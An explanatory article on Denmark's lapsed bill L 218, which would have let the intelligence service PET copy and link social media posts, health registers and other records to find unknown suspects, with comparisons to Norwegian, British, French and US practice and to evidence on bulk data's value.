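# Suspicionless police databases: whether linking social media with health records can generate suspects

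## What a suspicionless police database is

A suspicionless police database is a large store of records about ordinary people that a police force or police intelligence service copies, joins and searches without individual grounds for suspecting the people in it. The clearest case is a Danish bill, L 218. Peter Hummelgaard, then Denmark's justice minister, introduced it on 25 April 2025 to amend the act that governs Politiets Efterretningstjeneste (PET), Denmark's domestic security and intelligence service, which is part of the police. Parliament never passed the bill, but its text describes how such a database would work, from copying the records to deleting them.

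The central chapter of Justitsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om Politiets Efterretningstjeneste (PET)* (2025), the bill as the Ministry of Justice drafted it, concerns large datasets (*større sammenhængende datasæt*). These are collections that PET holds without assessing whether each item matters to its work. PET could build them from publicly available sources, including social media, or request them from other Danish authorities, which would have to hand them over. It could also take in collections that overwhelmingly concern people who do not live in Denmark. The legal test would apply to each dataset as a whole and would be looser for some sources than for others.

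PET would keep these datasets in an environment separate from its other records. There it could translate and structure the data, study general trends, and carry out target discovery (*målopdagelse*), the search for people not yet known to the police who may deserve investigation. It could link datasets for this search. It would have to delete each dataset after five years, but could extend that period by up to five years at a time, to a maximum of 20 years.

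A hypothetical 34-year-old woman works in a warehouse in Odense and has written about forty angry public comments on Facebook about Danish arms exports over two years. In 2019 a psychiatric ward treated her for a psychosis, and a health register holds the diagnosis. She has committed no offence and nobody at PET has heard of her. Under L 218, PET could receive her comments in a dataset copied from public pages and her diagnosis in an extract from the register. It could then join the two and search for a combination of traits that she has. The data would not include her private messages, because PET needs a court order to read them and the bill did not change that rule.

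Under the bill, PET could collect the health data in the example, but not at will. In *Teknisk gennemgang af forslag til lov* (2025), a walkthrough of the bill dated 19 May 2025, Justitsministeriet rejected the idea that PET could collect all health information about all Danes. PET could take whole registers only in exceptional cases, and sensitive data such as health records only for especially weighty reasons. It could still collect parts of registers that include diagnoses.

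### Person first or data first

At a Danish parliamentary hearing on 28 August 2025, Birgitte Arent Eiriksson, director of the legal think tank Justitia, argued that the bill L 218 would reverse how PET, the police intelligence service, works. PET now finds the relevant person and then all the data, whereas under L 218, she said, it would find all the data first and then the relevant person. Her slides are in Folketinget's *Høring om lovforslag om Politiets Efterretningstjeneste (PET)* (2025).

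In an ordinary investigation, something such as a tip, a seized phone or a name in another case draws police attention to a person. The police then search registers and websites for information about that person, so they have a reason, however weak, for every record they collect. For a suspicionless database, the police collect records without such a reason. Any reason to look at a particular person has to come from analysing the records, possibly many years after that person wrote a comment or saw a doctor.

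PET can already look into people who are not suspects. According to Eiriksson's slides, current law requires no suspicion in PET's core field, the prevention and investigation of terrorism and crimes against the state. It only bars PET from handling information whose relevance is remote or theoretical. L 218 would remove the main barrier keeping whole populations out of PET's systems, the relevance test for each item when it is collected.

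Justitsministeriet answered that little would change for the individual. PET can already consult public websites and other authorities' registers, so, the ministry argued, having one's data in a stored dataset is much like having them on social media or in a register. It added that the great majority of the records would only be stored and later deleted, without any employee ever using them. Eiriksson agreed that the types of information would stay the same, but objected that the bill changed whom PET could collect information about, when, and for what purposes.

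The ministry's comparison works when an officer looks up one record about one person, but much less well for target discovery. An officer who consults a register today must have somebody in mind. Someone who holds a copy of the register, joined to copies of other data, can search for everyone in it who fits a description, which is impractical with single lookups. The woman in Odense could live her whole life under the present rules without anyone having reason to look her up.

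Some uses of a large dataset do not aim to identify anyone. Eiriksson's example of such a general analysis was studying whether left-wing extremism is growing in Danish Facebook groups. Other uses involve searching for a name that PET already has. The ministry placed these searches outside the separate environment, under the ordinary rules of the PET Act, though critics at the hearing also wanted them to require prior permission. Target discovery falls between these two uses. Eiriksson illustrated it with a service that links health information, social-service information and online activity to pick out a potential future criminal.

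### Places, persons, hits and suspects

"Predictive policing" covers two practices. In one, software ranks streets or districts by the crime it expects there, usually from past reports, and the police send patrols accordingly. The other makes forecasts about people and produces a list of names. Danish authorities have had tools for both for about a decade. EDRi's *New legal framework for predictive policing in Denmark* (2017), an article from a European network of digital-rights groups, reports that the Danish police and PET bought a platform from the American data-analysis company Palantir. The public summary of the requirements listed hotspot analysis, which concerns places, and social network analysis, which concerns people and their ties. The justice minister at the time confirmed to a member of parliament that this amounted to predictive policing.

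A wrong forecast about a street wastes a patrol and may expose its residents to more police stops than they deserve, whereas a wrong forecast about a person is recorded in that person's file, and she may never learn of it. Forecasts about people are the kind at issue here because only they can produce a suspect.

L 218 involves analysis of both places and persons. Some of the analyses the ministry had in mind would identify places on the internet where people risk becoming radicalised, which is hotspot analysis moved online. Others would show which circles and persons PET should take an interest in. The two kinds are harder to separate online than in a city. A street has passers-by, but if PET singles out a small, closed-minded forum with forty regular writers, it comes close to singling out those forty people.

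A *hit* is a person whom an automated analysis singles out, before any human check. A *suspect* is a person against whom the police hold individual grounds for suspicion. If a search returns the name of the woman in Odense, she is a hit, but she becomes a suspect only when the police have grounds to suspect her in particular. The software may have confused her with someone of the same name, or correctly matched her to a pattern that means nothing.

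Under the bill, L 218, once an analysis turned up information about specific people, the ordinary rules of the PET Act would govern everything PET did with that information. PET could open an inquiry into such a person only if the usual conditions were met, and the ministry stressed that the bill did not change those conditions. Adam Diderichsen, an associate professor at the Royal Danish Defence College, told the hearing that this assurance was incorrect.

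Both sides have a point. The wording of the conditions would stay the same, but the conditions depend on relevance, and a match in a large dataset is a new kind of fact that an officer could offer as proof of relevance. The usual conditions do not require suspicion either, so PET could examine a hit, collect more about the person it identifies and keep a file on them without their ever becoming a suspect in the sense used here. Whether such a database can generate suspects depends on whether a hit only tells an officer where to look or becomes the ground for suspicion itself.

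### What became of L 218

The bill grew out of an evaluation of the PET Act that the Ministry of Justice completed in June 2022. Both PET and two independent intelligence experts used the evaluation to press for PET to work with larger amounts of data. In 2024 a broad parliamentary majority acted on another part of the evaluation by strengthening oversight of the intelligence services, but left the data question unresolved.

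In February 2025 the ministry sent a draft out for the usual four weeks of public consultation. It then held an extra round for media representatives, after which it strengthened the protection of journalists' sources. Critics of the draft were already raising objections that the bill would continue to face. Retspolitisk Forening's *Høringssvar over Lov om ændring af lov om Politiets Efterretningstjeneste PET* (2025), a response from a Danish association for legal policy, lists among its concerns the collection of data without a concrete requirement of relevance and the storage of copies of public registers without logging.

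Hummelgaard introduced the bill on 25 April with a planned start date of 1 October 2025. On 8 May he wrote to parliament's legal affairs committee to ask it to postpone the proceedings. The hearing of 28 August took place during that pause, with speakers from PET, the medical profession, human rights bodies and academia. Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 1490 (Alm. del) fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2025), his reply of 24 September to a committee question, confirms the request of 8 May. In it Hummelgaard promised to spend the coming months considering how to adjust the bill without fundamentally weakening the new tools.

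By then its time was nearly up. Under the Danish constitution a bill that parliament has not passed lapses when the parliamentary year ends, in early October, and also when an election intervenes. L 218 therefore lapsed in October 2025. The government's own planning fits this. The list of bills that Justitsministeriet gave parliament that month contains a bill with the same title, due in the second half of February 2026, and there would have been no need to introduce it again had L 218 still been alive. (A copy of L 218 printed from the state's legal database in December 2025 carries the label *Gældende*, "in force". That cannot mean that the bill had become law.)

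The new version was also delayed. *Status for lovforslag mv. 2025/26* (2026), a list that the Prime Minister's Office (Statsministeriet) issued on 3 February 2026, schedules it for the first half of April, but the general election took place in March, before that date.

Since then the signs have been ambiguous. The justice minister is now Nicolai Wammen, a Social Democrat like Hummelgaard. In August, B.T.'s *Minister bekræfter lov om fodlænke på ustraffede* (2026) reported that Wammen had confirmed plans for a different law, also delayed by the election, under which people whom PET assesses as dangerously radicalised could have to wear an ankle tag without a conviction. On 20 November Wammen promised a further bill to give PET "better tools", after PET and the police had foiled an attempt to kill a Ukrainian-American citizen in Denmark, which PET attributes to Russian intelligence services.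 B.T.'s *Regering vi skærpe straffe efter attentatforsøg og styrke PET* (2026) does not connect these tools with large datasets, but they may well include them. As of early December 2026, L 218's dataset chapter does not appear to have returned to parliament in any bill, and PET does not have the powers it would have granted.

L 72, a current bill, is easily confused with L 218 because it also concerns an intelligence service and large quantities of data, but it is not a successor to L 218. Defence minister Jeppe Bruus introduced it in October 2026. Teige (2026) explains in *Danish Spy Bill Tests Source Protection* that it deals with bulk interception of electronic communications by Forsvarets Efterretningstjeneste (FE), Denmark's foreign intelligence service, and with the independent bodies that would authorise and review it. Parliament is due to take its final decision on 18 December.

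### Similar systems elsewhere

Norwegian law permits part of this. Ingvild Bruce of the Norwegian Police University College told the Copenhagen hearing that it lets the police security service store openly available information for automated analysis, for five years at first and at most 15. The closest British example is Nectar, a pilot project that Bedfordshire Police run with Palantir and the neighbouring forces of Hertfordshire and Cambridgeshire. Using documents obtained under freedom of information law, Wilding and Milmo report in *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network* that the project aims at a single view of data from nine forces at first, and perhaps eventually from the whole country. It builds profiles of suspects and of people "about to commit a criminal offence", but also of victims, witnesses and children, and the data include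 health records, political opinions and trade union membership. Palantir denies that the police use its software for predictive policing and points out that the software only organises data that the forces already hold. Under L 218, by contrast, PET would have brought in registers that other authorities had compiled for quite different purposes.

French police files contain much the same kinds of data as the Danish proposal. The Connexion's *French police to add extra data to intelligence files* describes three of them: PASP, kept by the police, GIPASP, kept by the gendarmerie, and EASP, used for background checks on applicants for sensitive public posts. On 4 January 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, let stand new rules that allow officers to record health data in these files, including mental health problems that "reveal a dangerous nature", along with usernames,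 photographs and comments from social media. Unions of magistrates, lawyers and teachers had objected, and critics found the definition of who belongs in the files too vague. But French officers open a file on someone who has already come to their attention, as a suspected terrorist, a likely attacker or a job applicant, and then add the social media posts and psychiatric history to it.

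## Why governments say they need it

L 218 grew out of a practical complaint from PET, which may already collect large amounts of data but must go through them within four weeks and then file or delete them. If the data concern a group of people PET has not identified beforehand, it must work out as quickly as it can which of them are relevant and delete the data on the rest at once. PET's *Udkast til tale til brug for den offentlige høring* (2025), the speech drafted for its legal director at the August hearing, describes the PET Act as a law from a time when computers mostly kept records in order and the archive stood in cupboards in the cellar. PET now wants to collect large batches of data and keep them for longer without going through them systematically.

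The government's case starts with the threats to Denmark. When Justitsministeriet introduced the bill, PET rated the terrorist threat four out of five and described a broad and lasting espionage threat, mainly from Russia and China. Ministers have since put more weight on Russia. In a press release of 25 September, *Regeringen vil sikre kæmpe saltvandsindsprøjtning i PET og politiet* (2026), Justitsministeriet cited the Russian threat as the reason for new demands on PET and the police. After news of the foiled assassination in November, three opposition parties backed the government's proposals, including the promised "better tools" for PET, according to B.T.'s *Oppositionspartier bakker op om strammere linje over for Rusland* (2026).

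The Danish Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd), one of the bill's main critics, does not deny any of this. It accepts in *Dataetisk konsekvensvurdering af lovforslag om Politiets Efterretningstjeneste (PET)* (2025) that the threats may be a legitimate reason to strengthen PET's analysis. The dispute is over whether they justify holding data about everybody, and the government makes four arguments for doing so.

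### Harmless items that matter once joined

The first argument is that an item of information that incriminates nobody on its own can be decisive for preventing terrorism once someone links it to other items. The notes to the PET Act made this argument in 2013, comparing intelligence work to doing a jigsaw puzzle. The ministry repeated the comparison in the text of the bill, L 218, and again in Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 1466 (Alm. del) fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2025), an answer to a parliamentary question.

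PET told the hearing that, to expose a spy or a travelling saboteur, it would combine identity and passport details, social media data and travel routes, and compare the result with its own intelligence or that of partner services. Suppose a visitor's passport is a month old, his social media profile has no history before last spring, and he has flown twice to towns with naval harbours. Each fact is innocent on its own. An officer who saw all three would want to know more, but officers cannot check every traveller by hand.

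Another argument is that the importance of one item often becomes clear only when a second arrives, perhaps years later, so a rule that makes PET judge each item on arrival forces it to discard information that may later matter. PET also wants to know what ordinary traffic on open platforms looks like, which it calls the normal picture, so that it can notice a foreign disinformation campaign before an election. It can only learn this by keeping a lot of ordinary traffic.

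PET's most detailed example is hypothetical. A youth-crime adviser for a municipality in southern Zealand reports that young people are sharing right-wing extremist content on a gaming platform and talking about a possible attack. Most such talk is empty, but under L 218, PET could copy six months of open communication from user profiles in the area and look for words, patterns and networks that suggest someone is moving from talk to action. Mild cases would lead to school visits or conversations, and serious ones to an ordinary investigation with court orders. PET said it could not do this effectively today and might never find the boys involved.

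The example is persuasive, but it supports something narrower than the bill. The search starts from a tip, covers one platform, one region and half a year, and needs no health data or public register. A rule that let PET keep a dataset for longer once it had a concrete concern would cover the case, and would mainly affect the boys' classmates. The example is a much weaker argument for collecting data before anyone has reported anything.

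The jigsaw image has the same limit. The 2013 notes used it for people whom PET was examining without being sure that they meant to commit a crime. Current law lets PET obtain data from other authorities without real suspicion, but according to the ministry's answer, there has to be some probability that the data will help, for instance because someone belongs to a circle that PET is looking into. The pieces in a jigsaw box all belong to one picture. In records about millions of unconnected people, the software will also find pieces that fit by accident, and for something as rare as terrorism, these accidental matches far outnumber the real ones.

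Dataetisk Råd, Denmark's data ethics council, also objected that linking seemingly harmless data can reveal anyone's politics, religion or health, even if none of the datasets contains that information. Linking is unusually easy in Denmark because all public registers identify each person by the same number. So if the ministry is right that data reveals more when combined, the database is more intrusive than its contents suggest.

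The government has not described a use for the health data, and none of the examples in PET's speech involves them. The bill requires especially weighty reasons but does not specify what those could be. The Danish Medical Association's representative told the hearing that the government owed citizens an explanation of why and when PET needed such access. In slides that Folketinget published, Thomas Birk Kristiansen, a doctor who advises the Danish College of General Practitioners, guessed that the reason might be a belief that lone attackers tend to be mentally ill. Against this he cited a meta-analysis from the Campbell Collaboration, a network that reviews social research. By his account, it found no link between terrorism and mental illness and advised against profiling. An average over all terrorists could still hide a higher rate of mental illness among those who act alone, but even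 then a diagnosis would not be a useful sign, since nearly everyone who has one is harmless.

### Searches that leave no trace

Justitsministeriet's walkthrough of the bill gives a second argument, that the overriding purpose of holding datasets in-house is to let PET search them without leaving tracks that the wrong people, such as a foreign intelligence service, could follow. Hummelgaard made the same point in a letter of 8 July to the chair of the Data Ethics Council, published by Justitsministeriet (2025), saying that PET needs to work in closed systems where foreign services cannot observe what it does.

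Secrecy is a strong argument for copying data from foreign platforms. If PET looks up one profile, the company that runs the platform, or a government with access to the company, may learn which person interests Danish intelligence. If PET copies a hundred thousand profiles, an observer learns very little. The problem is milder with Danish registers, where a search leaves an entry in the authority's log that its staff may see. The bill's notes say a copy would let PET search a register without the search appearing in that log. The authority would also have to hand over the data without judging whether PET met the conditions, so that PET need not share its reasons.

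But a log also protects the people in the register, because it lets someone outside PET discover an improper search. Retspolitisk Forening objects to unlogged copies for this reason. PET told the hearing that it logs what its staff do in its own systems, and the independent oversight body, Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne, could inspect those logs. A record would still exist, but fewer people could see it. Dataetisk Råd added that the authority that compiled a register would lose the chance to question a request or to warn PET about the quality of the data, which often make little sense to people who do not know how staff entered them. A single store of sensitive records, kept for up to 20 years, would also be a target for foreign intelligence services.

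A separate, less intrusive provision in L 218 would have given PET direct electronic access to the registers, so it could retrieve a record it was entitled to without first writing to the authority. The ministry said this too would reduce the risk of revealing whom PET was interested in. It would hide less than a full copy, since the authority's system would presumably still log the access, but everyone else's records would stay with the authority.

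The secrecy argument also covers only part of what PET would do with the copies. Secrecy matters most when PET already has a particular person in mind, and under the bill searches for such a person would follow the ordinary rules. A need to hide those searches is a reason to hold a copy, but not to run target discovery on it.

### Encrypted messages

The third argument, which the bill makes in one sentence, is that PET increasingly faces opponents who use sophisticated encrypted communication. At the hearing, PET added that tapping telephones and watching suspicious people in the street is no longer enough, because radicalised people do not necessarily meet and much of their contact takes place online. If the police cannot read people's messages to each other, they need to learn more from what encryption does not hide, such as public posts, travel and official records.

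The encryption argument is reasonable up to a point. But PET needs a court order to tap phones, and it taps those of people it already has grounds to suspect. If those taps now yield less, PET has a reason to gather more about the same people. To justify gathering data on everyone else, it must also assume that people nobody suspects give themselves away in public. Young extremists often do post openly, and PET is probably right that some attackers will come from among them. But the encryption argument is about trained saboteurs who encrypt everything, and they are much less likely to leave anything useful on an open page.

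PET told the hearing that under the present rules it already follows open and closed forums on some platforms and has averted several terrorist attacks that had an online dimension. PET and the police also foiled the September 2026 assassination plot without L 218's powers. According to B.T., PET believes that the plot was to be carried out by members of Loyal to Familia, a banned street gang and the kind of group that Danish police already watch. These cases do not show how many plots PET misses because of the present rules, and PET expects the growth in data to make those rules inadequate. But given these successes, the government cannot cite online threats in general as proof that the law prevents PET from dealing with them.

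### Data that nobody reads

The fourth argument is the ministry's claim, already described, that having data stored unread affects a person about as much as appearing in a register or online. In the notes to the bill, Justitsministeriet turned this into a legal position. It held that storing a large dataset interferes with a person no more than PET being able to collect the same data but not doing so. It also held that storage is not a sign that PET is interested in anyone, and that it is much less intrusive than a file on a named person.

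Most people would surely rather be one of six million entries in a locked database than have a file of their own. But "unread" means only that no employee has read the data. Software would still go through it, because that is the purpose of the database. Eiriksson called this a substantial interference with all Danes, even though nobody would look directly at most people's data, because anyone whose data looked abnormal could be singled out. The European Court of Human Rights has long treated police storage of personal data as an interference in itself.

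The fourth argument also fits poorly with the first. If items become revealing once PET joins them, then a joined store is not equivalent to the same items held separately by a health register, a tax office and Facebook. The ministry can say that the data remain as harmless in the store as they were before, or that joining them gives them their value, but it is hard to see how it can say both about the same records.

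It also used the argument to justify removing a safeguard. Today anyone can ask the oversight body to check whether PET is wrongly processing data about them. L 218 would have excluded the stored datasets from that right, on the ground that a check would force staff to open records that nobody had opened, so the woman in Odense could not have had anyone check whether PET held her diagnosis.

The database might do some harm before anyone searches it. Dataetisk Råd cited a survey by Norway's data protection authority in which 26 per cent of respondents had refrained from signing a petition, and 16 per cent had limited their online searches, for fear of how others might interpret their data. The council admitted that such effects are hard to measure, and the survey was not about a database like this one. Doctors at the hearing feared that patients who suspect PET can obtain their records might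 hold things back or stay away. Kristiansen asked whether untreated psychiatric illness might be a greater danger than PET's lack of health data. Anette Hygum of the Danish Council on Ethics recommended that if the bill came back, authorities should not have to hand over any health information.

### Does bulk data prevent terrorism?

The most damaging reply to the four arguments as a whole came from Dataetisk Råd, which concluded on 19 June 2025 that the bill does not document that mass data collection works against terrorism. Without such documentation, the council said, nobody can judge whether so large an interference is necessary. It asked for a justification comparing mass analysis with targeted methods.

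The government had only the advice that PET and two outside experts, with backgrounds in the Norwegian and British services, gave in the 2022 evaluation. These are informed opinions about what the service needs, from people who have done the work, but nobody measured anything. Hummelgaard's letter of 8 July, a reply to the council's letter of 7 May, pointed to the same evaluation and contained no evidence of effect.

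The council's own evidence came from the United States. It cited a 2014 review by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, of the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. These records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The council also cited an analysis by the think tank New America of 225 terrorism cases after September 2001. The collection of phone records had an identifiable role in starting at most 1.8 per cent of those cases. The council added that PET's methods might still prove more effective.

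The Board, which had access to classified material, examined the 12 cases in which the phone records had played a part, out of 54 counter-terrorism successes the intelligence agencies had publicised. It found no threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation, and only one case in seven years in which they had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect. That man was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him without them. The Board voted three to two to recommend ending the programme. Rachel Brand, one of the dissenters, objected that a programme can be worth having before it has stopped a plot. This is a fair point about rare events, though the same could be said of almost any programme.

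The Board's findings are weaker evidence against L 218 than they seem. The Board studied one type of data, which analysts searched by starting from a telephone number they already had reason to suspect, rather than by looking for unknown people across several joined datasets. Software has also become far better at analysing large amounts of text since 2014.

A British review reached a much more favourable result. In 2016 David Anderson, then the United Kingdom's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, published his *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, which parliament had wanted before it passed a new surveillance law. He and a security-cleared team, including a technical expert, an experienced investigator and a lawyer, examined about 60 case studies from the intelligence agencies and questioned officials about them. One of the four powers under review covered bulk personal datasets,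 in which most of the people are of no interest to the agencies and are unlikely ever to be. These datasets are very close to the Danish large dataset.

Anderson found a proven operational case for bulk personal datasets. He concluded that the agencies used them mainly to identify targets and learn more about them, and that for some work, particularly analysing patterns and detecting anomalies, the agencies had no practicable alternative. Where other methods did exist, they were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive. This is the best official support for PET's position. However, much of the work involves identifying a person from a fragment, such as part of a name or a travel date, so the agency already has a lead. Anderson's task also did not include deciding whether the powers were proportionate. The agencies supplied the case studies, which were successes and so do not show how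 many false leads the same searches produced.

The British debate has since shifted from whether the datasets are useful to how easily the agencies can get them. In 2023 Anderson, by then a member of the House of Lords, reviewed the surveillance law again and recommended lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, and Parliament adopted such rules in 2024. L 218 relied on a similar idea when it set the lowest threshold for publicly available sources. Neither step included a new assessment of what the datasets contribute.

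### Norway and Sweden

Norway had the same debate before it passed its law on openly available information. Ingvild Bruce's slides, published by Folketinget, list the Norwegian government's four reasons. The government said that PST, the police security service, had to be able to act as the country's domestic intelligence service, identify departures from the normal situation, train and use automated analysis tools, and keep up with what happens online.

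The second and fourth reasons are close to PET's. In the third, the Norwegian government was more candid than the Danish side, naming automated analysis as one of the purposes of the store. PET assured the hearing that its analysts would do the analysis and that it had no intention of letting artificial intelligence or algorithms profile people. The Norwegian law is also narrower than L 218. It covers only openly available information, so nobody had to explain why a security service needs copies of public registers or health data. PST may store the information only if it assumes this to be necessary, whereas under L 218 PET could have copied public sources as long as it could not rule out in advance that the dataset might matter.

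The narrower law drew much the same criticism. The objections Bruce lists include mass surveillance, a chilling effect, a failure to consider alternatives or anonymisation, and too few limits on later use of the data. In August 2025, Sweden had only a government inquiry's proposal for an act on how its security service may process personal data in special data collections. Like the new chapter in L 218, the act would set separate rules for such collections.

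Bruce accepted that openly available information is, as a starting point, less sensitive than health data, but argued that one has to assess a service's access to information as a whole. She also warned that a security service inside the police has an advantage in legal protection because its powers are limited, and could lose that advantage if those powers became too wide.

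## What data go in: social media, health records and other registers

Section 10 c of L 218 sorts data by whether they come from places open to the public, other Danish authorities, or collections that overwhelmingly concern people who do not live in Denmark. What the data are about makes no difference, so a psychiatric diagnosis could be subject to a stricter or looser test depending on where PET found it.

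### The two thresholds

For public sources and collections about foreigners, the dataset as a whole need only be one that "can have importance" (*kan have betydning*) for PET's tasks. According to Justitsministeriet's notes to the bill, a dataset meets this test if PET cannot rule out in advance that it is relevant, but does not if its relevance is only theoretical or remote. The ministry took the phrase from section 3 of the current PET Act, which governs the information PET gathers.

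When the phrase applies to a whole dataset, the test gets easier to pass as the dataset grows. Suppose PET wants every public comment on the Facebook pages of Danish newspapers over one year. A few relevant comments among several million would give the collection some importance, and a larger collection is more likely to contain a few. The ministry writes that it would be natural for PET to consider leaving out some types of information, if it could do so without losing intelligence value or spending disproportionate resources. If a collection falls into smaller parts, PET would also have to consider dropping the useless ones. But the ministry sets no limit on a collection's size.

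Data from Danish authorities are subject to a stricter test. The dataset "must be assumed to have importance" (*må antages at have betydning*), which the ministry explains as a more concrete presumption that it will matter. PET's case is stronger if it needs the data for significant analyses, such as threat assessments or counter-terrorism work, particularly if it cannot get them elsewhere or use other data instead. The nature and extent of the data must also be proportionate to the gain. PET's wish to search a register secretly may also count, but only when secrecy is crucial, and it is never a sufficient reason by itself.

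PET already has to meet a test with the same wording when it asks an authority for information under section 4 of the PET Act. Section 4 limits such requests to preventing and investigating terrorism and crimes against the state, but section 10 c refers to PET's tasks in general, which include advising authorities, protecting people and assessing threats. The bill would also have added a new task at the top of that list, which was to provide the intelligence basis for PET's other work and for Danish security policy. Almost any large public register seems relevant to at least one of these tasks, although the proportionality requirement would still exclude some.

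### What counts as public

The ministry took its definition of "publicly available" from a 2017 provision for the ordinary police. It covers online newspapers, comment fields, blogs, company websites, academic publications, published registers and open discussions on social media, regardless of how or why the information became public. The test is whether anyone exercises real control over access, and the ministry does not regard requiring a subscription or a user account as real control. A comment that every logged-in Facebook user can see is therefore public, while emails, private chats and closed websites are not. It is unclear from the ministry's examples whether a Facebook group with thousands of members is public if its administrator admits everyone who asks.

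The woman in Odense posted her comments on arms exports publicly, so PET could copy them. If she deleted them the next day, PET could keep its copy under the same rules, because the comments were public when PET collected them. The same rules apply to a dataset that PET receives from FE, the foreign intelligence service, or from another country's service, as long as the contents were public when someone collected them.

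"Public" information also includes information that the people concerned never published, if anyone can get it on ordinary commercial terms, for instance by paying for a service. In the ministry's opinion, the existing PET Act already allows PET to buy data from data brokers, including brokers outside the EU. If a broker sells to anyone, PET could apparently buy its data and hold them under the looser test. It is less clear whether data from a broker that sells only to selected customers would count as public.

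Leaked data and material on the dark web also count as publicly available, unless someone has set up special mechanisms to protect the material. The ministry gives the example of information leaked from a foreign authority or website. Even an encrypted file is public if anyone can download it, and PET could decrypt it once it was in the separate environment. If a hacker stole therapy notes from a private clinic and posted them on an open forum, PET could hold them as publicly available data under the ministry's definition. The ministry justifies the looser test by comparing PET's collection with anyone's freedom to search the internet and download what is there. That comparison fits comments on a newspaper's website, which people write for strangers to read, but not therapy notes that patients wanted kept private.

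PET's copy of public information would have to match the source at the time of collection, but PET would not have to check that the information was true. If a website listed the wrong telephone number for someone, PET could leave the error in the dataset even after learning of it, and would have to correct it only if the number went into a case about a particular person.

Much of what people write on social media is political. Under section 11 of the PET Act, lawful political activity by someone resident in Denmark cannot in itself justify PET's handling of information about them, and this protection extends to posts on blogs and social networks. The ministry considers that large datasets could still contain such posts, because their political content would not be the reason for holding them. That is reasonable if PET copies a general forum in which some people discuss politics. It is less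 so if PET chooses the pages of groups that campaign against arms exports, since the group's opinions, though not any individual's, would then be the reason for the collection.

### Registers held by Danish authorities

The ministry gives two mild examples of register data, a list of people who hold a certain official licence and information on payments of public benefits. PET would normally obtain part of a register, and a whole one only in exceptional cases.

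The ministry does not specify how large a part of a register may be. Part of a health register might be one hospital's records, the records of everyone in the country with a certain diagnosis, or everyone's records with a few columns missing. The third would be nearly the whole register, and the second might be the most intrusive because it selects people by their illness.

The authority that handed over the data would not have to tell the people in the register, and the ministry intended that, as far as possible, they should not find out in any other way. This matches current practice when PET requests information about individuals. PET could not use the provision to get datasets from FE. The provision also would not affect the police's own central registers, because PET is part of the National Police and exchanges data with the rest of the force under other rules.

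### Collections about people abroad

The provision on foreigners would let PET take in, for example, another country's official register, even a leaked one. "Overwhelmingly" means that residents of Denmark make up only a small share of the entries. The term "residents" covers Danish citizens, other people with a right to stay who are in the population register, and asylum seekers who have lived at a known address in Denmark for more than six months.

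The ministry measures the share of Danish residents against the size of the whole collection and gives no percentage. If a travel database covered 40 million people and one in a hundred lived in Denmark, 400,000 residents, about one in fifteen of the population, would enter PET's systems under the looser test. PET would have to find out beforehand whether a collection included too many residents, for example by asking the foreign service that offered it. If PET discovered only later that there were too many, it would have to delete the entire dataset at once. PET could not take raw intercepted communications from FE or wholly unprocessed ones from foreign services, but it could take data that FE had already selected and processed.

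### How long PET could keep the data

PET would have to store large datasets apart from its other records, mainly so that the oversight body, Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne, could see which rules applied to which data. Section 10 e would let PET keep a dataset beyond the initial five years, up to the maximum of 20, only if important considerations relating to its tasks made this necessary. PET would have to delete a dataset sooner if it noticed that it no longer met the conditions for keeping the data.

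If PET copied the register with the Odense woman's diagnosis when she was 34, it could extend the deletion deadline three times and keep the copy until she was 54. Joining datasets would not extend the period, because a joined dataset would have to be deleted along with whichever part expired first. A translation would have to be deleted along with its original. But section 10 e limits how long PET can keep each copy, and its wording does not stop PET from later requesting a new copy of the same register, which would include a diagnosis from 2019 if the register still listed it.

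These rules would no longer apply to information that PET moved into a case about a particular person. The general deadline for such cases is 15 years after the last new information, and the bill would have raised it to 25 years in espionage cases.

A less noticed chapter of L 218 would have let PET collect and store data to develop or maintain the IT systems it needs. The chapter does not list permitted sources. PET would have to keep the data separate, use them for nothing else and delete them once the system no longer needed them, but there is no fixed deadline. Section 10 c would require other authorities to supply data, but they would not have to do so for this purpose. Even so, PET could collect test data more freely than data for analysis.

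### Health records

The Danish Medical Association wrote to parliament's legal affairs committee on 9 May 2025 that the bill would markedly change PET's access to health information and damage patients' trust. Hummelgaard replied to the association on 8 July that PET can already obtain health data under section 4, and that the bill would not make it easier to investigate individuals (Justitsministeriet, 2025). He repeated that PET could take health data as a dataset only for "especially weighty" reasons. The formal reply to the committee, Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 26 fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2025), restates the conditions without giving an example of such a reason.

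He was right that the access is not new. PET may already obtain psychiatric diagnoses if its chief or its head of legal affairs approves the request. Obtaining and keeping the diagnoses of people in whom PET has no interest would have been new.

The "especially weighty" requirement is also weaker than the minister's answers suggest. Section 10 c does not include it or mention health. The requirement comes from the notes to the bill, which Danish lawyers use to interpret the statute, but PET itself would apply it when sending a request. In the general notes, the ministry attaches it only to data from Danish authorities, not to public sources or collections about foreigners. If the woman in Odense had described her psychosis in a public post, PET could have collected the post under the looser test. The same test would apply to the stolen therapy notes.

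Section 10 c does not exclude any category of personal information. Thomas Birk Kristiansen, the doctor who spoke at the August hearing, argued in his letter to the committee of 30 September 2025 (*L218*) that the act itself should list the types of data PET may obtain and exempt health data. He pointed out that Denmark has long publicly specified which phone data and DNA profiles the police may use, and that this has not weakened their work. He also argued that terrorists do not plan attacks around which registers are exempt. This seems right for health data at least, since a spy who learned that PET could not see hospital records would gain very little.

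Other police systems also contain health data. Nectar, the Bedfordshire pilot, covers much the same categories of data as those at issue in Denmark, but only for people who had already come to police attention in some way, whereas a Danish health register covers everyone who has been ill.

In a letter to the Danish parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, *Henvendelse til Retsudvalget vedrørende L 218*, Kristiansen (2025) wrote that the US Department of Homeland Security had for years used health, tax and education data to monitor and profile Americans without their consent. He cited only one news article for this. But in 2025 the agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, did give immigration officers access to members' data, and a group of states sued to stop it. Health registers contain addresses, which are more useful than diagnoses for finding people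 to deport. A rule that mentions only the sensitivity of medical information can miss that use.

### Genetic data

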